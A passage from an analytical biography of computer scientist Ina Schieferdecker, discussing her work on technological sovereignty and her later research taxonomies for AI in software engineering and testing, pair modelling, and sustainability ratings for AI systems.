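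They describe eight ways technology can strengthen or weaken a state's control over its affairs. Growth depends on technology, for instance, but companies often understand a new product before regulators do and set their own rules in the meantime. New infrastructure can create dependence on foreign suppliers, a concern in the dispute over equipment from the Chinese company Huawei in European mobile networks. Batteries and electronics need rare earths, and China met more than 90 percent of global demand for them at the time. Renewable energy, by contrast, reduces dependence on imported fossil fuels.

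March and Schieferdecker consider it insufficient to regulate technologies once they are on the market, because designers build values into a product. If an engineer designs a phone service that needs a central store of everyone's movements, a later privacy law can restrict access to the store but cannot easily remove it. A society that wants a different design has to take part in the development. In 2019, Schieferdecker had similarly wanted developers to consider sustainability from the beginning. The article lists energy consumption, along with security and the use of data, among the properties over which a sovereign society should have a say.

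#### Why sovereignty needs trade

March and Schieferdecker separate sovereignty from autarky by distinguishing the ability to make a technology from actually making all of it. This ability gives a country more choices, including importing. They also argue that the ability improves trade, partly because a buyer who cannot judge a product's quality gets a worse deal.

Suppose half of the routers on the world market are secure and worth 1,000 euros to a buyer, and the other half have a hidden flaw and are worth 400. Buyers who cannot tell them apart will pay no more than the average, 700 euros. If a secure router costs 800 euros to make, its manufacturer loses money and withdraws, leaving only flawed routers on sale. A laboratory that can detect the flaw solves this problem, even if its country makes no routers, because buyers can then pay between 800 and 1,000 euros for a router they know is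 secure.

Research at home also helps companies use foreign technology, since engineers who work in a field recognise useful results from abroad and know how to adapt them. Countries that develop a technology first can export it until others learn to make it more cheaply, and then they need something newer. Trade in turn supports research by providing larger markets, stronger competition and access to other people's discoveries.

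March and Schieferdecker report clear support for the effect of technological skill on exports. Early studies found little effect of exports on skill, but more recent ones found a strong effect. Many of those studies measured the productivity of companies, and March and Schieferdecker themselves extended the findings to the sovereignty of societies.

#### What governments should do

Under this definition, research, education and innovation policy matter most. March and Schieferdecker want the state to make and enforce rules for new technologies, but point out that this also requires officials with technical knowledge. They also want it to fund research beyond the basic stage and help companies apply the results. The state should act as an early customer, promote common standards while research is still under way, and sometimes support a domestic version of a technology that others already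 sell. Citizens need enough education to make informed choices about the technologies they use.

Their best example is extreme ultraviolet lithography, a method of printing the patterns on microchips. The light has such a short wavelength that it can produce structures smaller than 10 nanometres, but the method requires extremely precise mirrors and a very powerful light source. The German companies Zeiss and Trumpf supply these to ASML, the Dutch manufacturer of the machines. European research programmes had supported the underlying work since around 1990, and the German government had spent nearly 100 million euros on the method since 1998.

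Europe made only 10 percent of the world's chips in 2020 and bought most of the chips it used from others. But it had a strong position in the industry through the Dutch company ASML, which had over 60 percent of the market for lithography machines and supplied Intel, Samsung and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC.

The other example, Industrie 4.0, is less convincing. The German government began this initiative in 2011 to connect machines and products in factories through digital networks. March and Schieferdecker conclude that Germany achieved technological sovereignty in manufacturing, and cite its rank as the second-largest exporter of machinery and manufacturing's share of almost 20 percent of GDP. But Germany was strong in manufacturing before 2011, and they acknowledge that the initiative built on that strength, so the figures don't show what would have happened without it. March and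 Schieferdecker also worked for one of the two ministries that ran the initiative, and they include no case in which public support failed.

### The objection from protectionism

Economists since David Ricardo have argued that countries gain by specialising and trading. A country that insisted on making all its own chips, medicines and software would pay more for most of them. But a country can have the skills that March and Schieferdecker list and still import most of what it uses, which is a good answer to critics who equate sovereignty with making everything at home.

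A more practical worry is that once governments have adopted the word, any industry that wants a subsidy or a tariff can claim that the nation's sovereignty depends on it. The Council for Technological Sovereignty's *Focus on technological sovereignty* (2025) reports that state intervention in favour of selected domestic industries and companies rose significantly worldwide over six years, typically in the name of competitiveness and technological sovereignty. A related analysis examines how great the risk of an inefficient international division of labour has become, according to idw. The council advises the ministry on this policy, so the concern is not confined to the policy's opponents.

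The definition gives a government only limited help in resisting such demands. It does not support protection that builds no skills, such as a permanent tariff on goods that domestic companies already make well. But protection can also build skills. Suppose a government puts a 30 percent tariff on foreign routers for ten years so that a new domestic manufacturer can learn the business. Buyers pay more and foreign manufacturers lose sales, but if the plan works, the country gains an ability it lacked and so becomes more sovereign under March and Schieferdecker's definition. They could reply that weaker competition reduces the incentive to innovate, which is one of their own arguments for trade, but they provide no way to weigh that loss against the gain.

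The distinction between ability and production also works better for some technologies than for others. A laboratory can learn to test routers without making any, but engineers learn to run an advanced chip factory largely by running one, and they lose the skill if it closes. A government that wants to keep the ability to make chips may therefore have to keep the factory. March and Schieferdecker add that sovereignty is a permanent task. This is reasonable for research, but it makes it harder to say when a subsidy should end.

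Other authors pay more attention to the costs. Edler, Blind and colleagues (2023), in *Technology sovereignty as an emerging frame for innovation policy*, take a position between a naive globalism that neglects the risks of collaboration and a near-autarky that ignores the cost of duplicating what other countries already do. The Austrian research centre FIW (2023), which cites March and Schieferdecker, sees buying from a variety of suppliers in countries friendly to the EU as a second route to sovereignty. It concludes that governments need trade and industrial policy as well as innovation policy. Buying from several suppliers may cost less than building a domestic industry, but governments then have to decide which countries count as friendly.

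March and Schieferdecker thus show that technological sovereignty need not mean autarky, but not that governments will stop short of protectionism. A government that wanted to avoid protectionism would need limits on cost and duration, which the definition doesn't supply.

### Supervisory posts

While at the ministry, Schieferdecker also helped to oversee five research and innovation bodies. The roles and dates come from her CV.

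| Body | What it does | Her role | Dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| CISPA Helmholtz Center for Information Security | Research on computer security and privacy | Chair of the supervisory board | December 2019 to November 2023 |
| Karlsruhe Institute of Technology (KIT) | Combines a university with a national research centre | Member of the supervisory board | November 2019 to November 2023 |
| DFKI | Applied research on AI with partners from industry | Member of the supervisory board | March 2020 to June 2023 |
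| Federal Agency for Disruptive Innovation (SPRIND) | Funds inventions that could create new markets | Representative of the federal administration | June 2020 to June 2023 |
| Helmholtz Association | Germany's largest research organisation, which includes CISPA and part of KIT | Co-chair for the research field Information | February 2020 to June 2023 |

A supervisory board appoints or monitors an organisation's management and approves major plans, but does not direct individual research projects. Schieferdecker left the ministry in June 2023. Her posts at DFKI, SPRIND and the Helmholtz Association ended the same month, but she stayed on the boards of CISPA and KIT until November.

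## Research on AI and professional offices since 2023

After leaving the ministry, Schieferdecker went back to research. The bibliography dblp lists no computer science papers by her between 2020 and 2024. Her papers since then, unlike most of her earlier ones, have no co-authors. They cover how AI can help engineers build and test software, and how AI harms the environment.

Schieferdecker's website and her Berlin Science Week profile both describe her as an independent researcher and honorary professor of software-based innovation at TU Berlin. In Germany, an honorary professor usually teaches alongside other work and does not hold a salaried chair. According to her CV, the only source for the date, she took up the professorship in February 2021, while she was still a director-general.

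She also holds posts in two professional associations. The German Informatics Society (Gesellschaft für Informatik, GI) has an executive board, which handles everything its statutes do not assign to another body (Gesellschaft für Informatik, *Management*), and a larger committee, the Präsidium, which adopts its recommendations and public statements. She was one of seven candidates in the 2024 Präsidium election (Gesellschaft für Informatik, 2024). In January 2026 the Präsidium elected her to the executive board by 25 votes to none, with two abstentions (Gesellschaft für Informatik, *GI-Präsidiumssitzung am 29./30. Januar 2026 in Bensberg*, 2026). She is also the board member for policy recommendations at Informatics Europe, an association of university departments and research institutes (Informatics Europe, *Board*).

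Schieferdecker's website lists several smaller roles. She is a member of acatech, the German academy of engineering, and an honorary member of the German Testing Board. She also advises the consultancy ifok and the Barkhausen Institut, a research institute in Dresden.

### Classifying uses of AI in software engineering

Researchers now publish so much on AI in software engineering that it is hard to tell which tasks their tools cover and how much the tools do unaided. In *Augmenting software engineering with AI*, Schieferdecker (2024) proposed a taxonomy called ai4se. She first posted the paper under a different title, and a journal published it in 2026.

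The current version opens with a March 2025 forecast by Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, that AI might be writing essentially all code within twelve months.

ai4se describes each use of AI along four dimensions. The purpose can be to understand software, generate something new or improve what exists. The target is the activity that the AI supports, such as requirements, design, coding, testing, maintenance, deployment or managing the whole process. An extra label shows whether the engineers work with models of the software.

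The third dimension is the type of AI. Symbolic AI follows rules that people have written, while subsymbolic AI learns patterns from data. Generative AI produces text or code, and agentic AI plans and carries out a series of steps. Schieferdecker included a category for general AI but left it empty because she judged that no such system existed. A tool can belong to more than one type. For example, a language model that writes code is both generative and subsymbolic.

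For the fourth dimension, the level of autonomy, she adapted the levels used for self-driving cars. She tried out the whole scheme on published research, classifying 32 of the 229 studies her search found. Of these, 17 were on software engineering in general and 15 on work with models. The last column of the table shows the count of her classifications.

| Level | What the AI does | Studies |
|---|---|---|
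| No AI-assisted automation | Automates none of the engineer's work | 3 |
| AI-assisted options | Makes recommendations, which the developer chooses from and adapts | 5 |
| AI-assisted selection | Selects from options defined in advance | 11 |
| Partial automation | Decides in simple, standard cases | 13 |
| Full automation | Works without the developer | 0 |

A hypothetical tool shows how the dimensions work together. A bank gives the tool a diagram of its cash machine's states, and a language model writes test cases from it. The tool runs routine tests automatically, such as a withdrawal below the account balance, but prompts a tester for input on unusual ones. Its purpose is generating, its target is testing with models, its type is generative and its level is partial automation. If it only listed suggested tests, its level would drop to AI-assisted options. If it also planned its own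 steps and rewrote tests that failed to run, it would count as agentic, and "improving" would be added to its purposes.

Real tools are harder to classify. GitHub Copilot suggests code that a programmer can accept, change or ignore, which seems to fit AI-assisted options. Schieferdecker put an early study of Copilot under partial automation, but she put SimIMA, an assistant that suggests edits to engineering models, under AI-assisted options. There may be good reasons for the difference, but they aren't in the short definitions, and another reader could easily choose differently.

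The scale also lacks a level near the top for an AI agent that writes most of a large program while an engineer reviews the result. Such an agent does far more than decide simple cases, but it doesn't work without the developer. DAnTE, a rival taxonomy by Melegati and Guerra, divides this range into local, global and full generators. Schieferdecker considered the difference between the last two subtle and noted that no tool had reached either. She also called full automation "rather unrealistic" for complex, industrial-scale software. Twelve of her 32 studies date from before 2020 and only two involve agentic AI, so they are poor evidence of what tools can do in late 2026. DAnTE's finer division now looks more useful than it did when she wrote.

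She also published the taxonomy as an ontology, a machine-readable version that records relations between the categories. Researchers can query it like a database, for example to find every study that uses agentic AI to repair programs, and can add new studies.

### Big models and pair modelling

The taxonomy is the groundwork for a larger proposal. In 1987 the computer scientist Fred Brooks argued that deciding what software should do, designing it and testing it are harder than writing the code. If he was right, much of the difficulty remains even when AI writes code quickly. Engineers have long used models to deal with that difficulty, including the diagrams from which Schieferdecker and her colleagues once generated tests.

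Few companies use model-driven methods consistently. Schieferdecker cites a 2023 survey in which 37.4 percent of participants said that most of their projects and developers used them, while 46 percent reported limited use or none. She also searched GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and found models or parts of models in about 1 percent of files. Most described data or interfaces, and few described the design of a whole program. She warns that file counts are a crude measure, partly because they miss diagrams saved as images.

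Software models take work to draw and more work to keep up to date, and Schieferdecker hopes that AI can do much of it. AI learned to program from "big code", the enormous body of source code on the internet. She proposes an equivalent for software models called "big models", meaning large collections of diagrams and other descriptions of software, not large neural networks.

The idea depends on what she calls the model naturalness hypothesis. Earlier researchers had suggested that code resembles ordinary language in that programmers repeat themselves, so a machine can learn what usually comes next. Schieferdecker extends this to software models. A designer who draws a customer and an account will probably connect them, and an AI trained on thousands of such diagrams could suggest the connection. This is plausible, but the paper offers it as a hypothesis and reports no experiment that tests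 it.

A large enough collection of models would also have to exist. One of the biggest, the Lindholmen dataset, holds nearly 100,000 models from 22,000 GitHub projects. Microsoft trained its code-completion tool IntelliCode Compose on 1.2 billion lines of code, though lines of code and models are not directly comparable. Schieferdecker therefore wants designers to publish more models, and wants software to extract others from existing programs or records of programs running.

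Models extracted from code match it, so they are easy to keep current, though Schieferdecker concedes that they may have the wrong form or level of detail. Tests generated from them can also miss faults. Suppose a cash machine pays out money without checking the balance. A model extracted from its program will include this as normal behaviour, so tests generated from the model will pass. To find the fault, somebody still has to state independently what the machine should do.

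"Pair modelling" is her proposal for how people and AI could share that work. It adapts pair programming, in which one programmer writes code while another reviews it and thinks ahead. In her version, an engineer and an AI system build a model together and can swap roles. The engineer might draw the states of the cash machine, and the AI might flag that the machine never returns the card if the customer walks away. They could then swap roles, with the AI adding the missing state and the engineer checking it.

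The term "pair modelling" dates from 2008, but the AI partner is new. The paper contains no trial of pair modelling with engineers, so its effect on quality is an open question. The paper cites a 2023 study in which Chen and colleagues asked language models to turn written descriptions into diagrams. The models were fairly precise about classes and attributes but missed many of the relationships between them. If a bank's diagram needs ten relationships and the AI draws only four, all correct, a reviewer who checks only what is there will approve it. Later language models may do better, but the engineer still needs to know enough about the bank to notice an omission.

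### A taxonomy of AI for software testing

Schieferdecker found the ai4se taxonomy too coarse for software testing, where "testing" covers everything from checking a single function to attacking a network. She therefore introduced a second taxonomy, ai4st, in *Navigating the growing field of research on AI for software testing* (Schieferdecker, 2025). It keeps purpose, type of AI and level of automation, but replaces the general list of targets with a detailed vocabulary of testing. The vocabulary began with over 200 terms and drew mainly on the glossary of the International Software Testing Qualifications Board, which has over 600.

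To try it out, she started with papers from the 2025 International Conference on Software Engineering in Ottawa and the workshops and smaller conferences held alongside it, plus the papers they cited. She then searched two digital libraries for work published since 2020, which brought the total to 1,643 papers.

A program then compared titles and abstracts with her vocabulary. Papers with only one testing term often mentioned testing only in passing, so she kept the 949 that used at least two, counting variants such as "unit test" for "unit-level test". Of these, 656 also used AI terms. After reading and assessing the candidates, she had 38 papers to classify.

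Much of that drop was due to her exclusion rules. She excluded surveys, comparisons, benchmarks, research on how to test AI systems, and research on testing particular kinds of product, such as vehicles and cloud services. Some of the remaining papers covered tools that write unit tests, choose which tests to repeat after a change, or look for security holes.

The 38 papers covered 28 testing topics, every purpose and every level of automation that AI supports. They included all the types of AI except general AI and evolutionary algorithms, which improve solutions by repeated variation and selection. Her broader review had found no example of full automation, but the two results are compatible because a tool may be able to test a small program unaided long before any tool can build an industrial system unaided.

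The trial also exposed gaps in the vocabulary. The text analysis produced 40 candidates for new terms, including "flaky test", a test that sometimes passes and sometimes fails on the same software. Researchers discuss flaky tests at length, but the professional glossary has no entry for them. Finding such gaps may be the trial's most useful result, because a search vocabulary has to contain the words that researchers use.

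The trial is modest evidence that the taxonomy works. Schieferdecker designed the taxonomy, chose the papers and classified them herself. She added terms where they were missing, then reported that the enlarged vocabulary fitted the papers. A fairer test would classify new papers without changing the vocabulary. Her starting point, the conference in Ottawa, was also narrow, although most of the 38 papers had appeared elsewhere.

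The trial also had no second reader classify the same papers, so it can't show whether two people would agree. Even a high rate of agreement would need careful interpretation, because two readers who chose between "selection" and "partial automation" by tossing coins would still agree on about 19 of the 38 papers. A second reader might also have noticed an error in the results, which list "penetration testing" both among the new terms that the glossary defines and among those it lacks.

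She calls the work ongoing. She has put the vocabulary, taxonomy and selected papers online under a licence that lets others reuse and correct them, so other researchers can carry out the missing checks.

### Rating the sustainability of AI

Schieferdecker's other main subject since 2023, the environmental impact of AI, goes back to her years on the WBGU. She presented a research agenda on climate change and AI at the 2024 Weizenbaum Conference. The conference's theme was the close connection between digital and ecological change, according to the Weizenbaum Institute's *Uncertain Journeys into Digital Futures* (2025). She followed the agenda with a longer paper, *Is Your AI-Based System Five Star Sustainable?*, which appeared in print in 2025.

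The paper begins with the dispute over the dangers of AI. Some people consider a moratorium on developing and applying AI necessary, while others want to use AI against climate change and other environmental damage. Schieferdecker calls AI one of the most powerful tools available to humanity. In the abstract, she attributes the demand for a moratorium to others without endorsing it, then turns to how to measure and reduce AI's environmental impact.

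She calls the goal "Sustainable Intelligence". It combines using AI to reach environmental goals (AI for sustainability) with limiting the damage that AI itself does (sustainable AI). A system can succeed at one and fail at the other. For example, a program that saves a city 500 megawatt-hours of heating energy a year but takes 600 to run increases total energy use.

The paper closes with a "Rising Star system", meant to help developers share knowledge about environmental and social goals and report indicators and measurements for their systems in an open, standard form. The paper cites the scheme that the name echoes, a five-star rating for open data by Tim Berners-Lee, the inventor of the World Wide Web. Publishers earn the first star by putting data online under an open licence, and the others for machine-readable structure, a non-proprietary format, web addresses that identify the things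 described, and links to other people's data. Schieferdecker knew this approach well from the open data portals at Fraunhofer FOKUS.

Star ratings suit open data because anybody can open the file and check. Energy use is harder to check because the company that runs the data centre holds the figures and may prefer to keep them secret.

Suppose a company used 1,000 megawatt-hours to train a model that answers 10 billion questions a year. If each answer takes 0.3 watt-hours, the answers add 3,000 megawatt-hours, for a total of 4,000 in the first year. An outsider who knows only that an answer takes between 0.1 and 1 watt-hour would estimate a total between 2,000 and 11,000. If a star required a total below 5,000 megawatt-hours, the company would qualify, but an outsider couldn't confirm it from that range.

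A rating could get around this by giving a star for disclosure itself, whatever the figures are. A company with bad figures could still stay out, so customers would have to treat a missing rating as a bad sign. Standard measurements would also help, because otherwise one company might count only training while another also counted producing answers. The paper cites a project by the engineering association IEEE to write such a standard.

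Even with good data, somebody would have to decide what to count. Falk and van Wynsberghe (2023), whom Schieferdecker cites, wrote that the sustainability of AI is very difficult to assess because so many factors are involved. The SustAIn project, presented in AlgorithmWatch's *Sustainability criteria for Artificial Intelligence*, covers discrimination and social inequality as well as energy and resources. It uses more than 50 indicators, from the design of a system to the disposal of its hardware, according to elektroniknet's *Developing sustainable AI systems*. Five stars are much easier to read than 50 indicators, but somebody has to decide whether low energy use can make up for unfair decisions, and a single score hides that choice.

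*Impact Matters!* (2026) describes another possibility, a method for auditing projects that claim to use AI for the public good, devised with non-governmental organisations. It includes criteria for rating the result and is meant to produce findings the public can debate. An auditor can question a company's claims, which no one has to do before the company awards itself a star, but the auditor still needs access to the company's data. For large commercial systems, either approach would probably work only if a law or a major customer required disclosure.

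### Trust, risk and regulation

Schieferdecker's clearest recent remarks on trustworthy AI come at the end of the ai4se paper, where she writes that bias, fairness, transparency and privacy are more than technical hurdles and need people-centred solutions. She wants humans to stay involved to oversee the AI, protect the quality of the software and remain accountable for it. Pair modelling is partly meant to serve this purpose.

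She also sees risks in the model-driven methods she favours. When software turns a simple diagram into a program, the diagram can hide design decisions and biases, and it can become unclear who is responsible for them. For instance, a box marked "check applicant" in a bank's diagram doesn't show whether the finished program uses the applicant's postcode. She says the subject deserves its own paper.

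She had written about trust in AI before, in two book chapters published in 2019. She wrote one of them, "How to Safeguard AI", with Jürgen Großmann and Martin Schneider. The selected publications on her website and the 2025 titles listed on dblp include no papers on AI law or catastrophic risks from AI.
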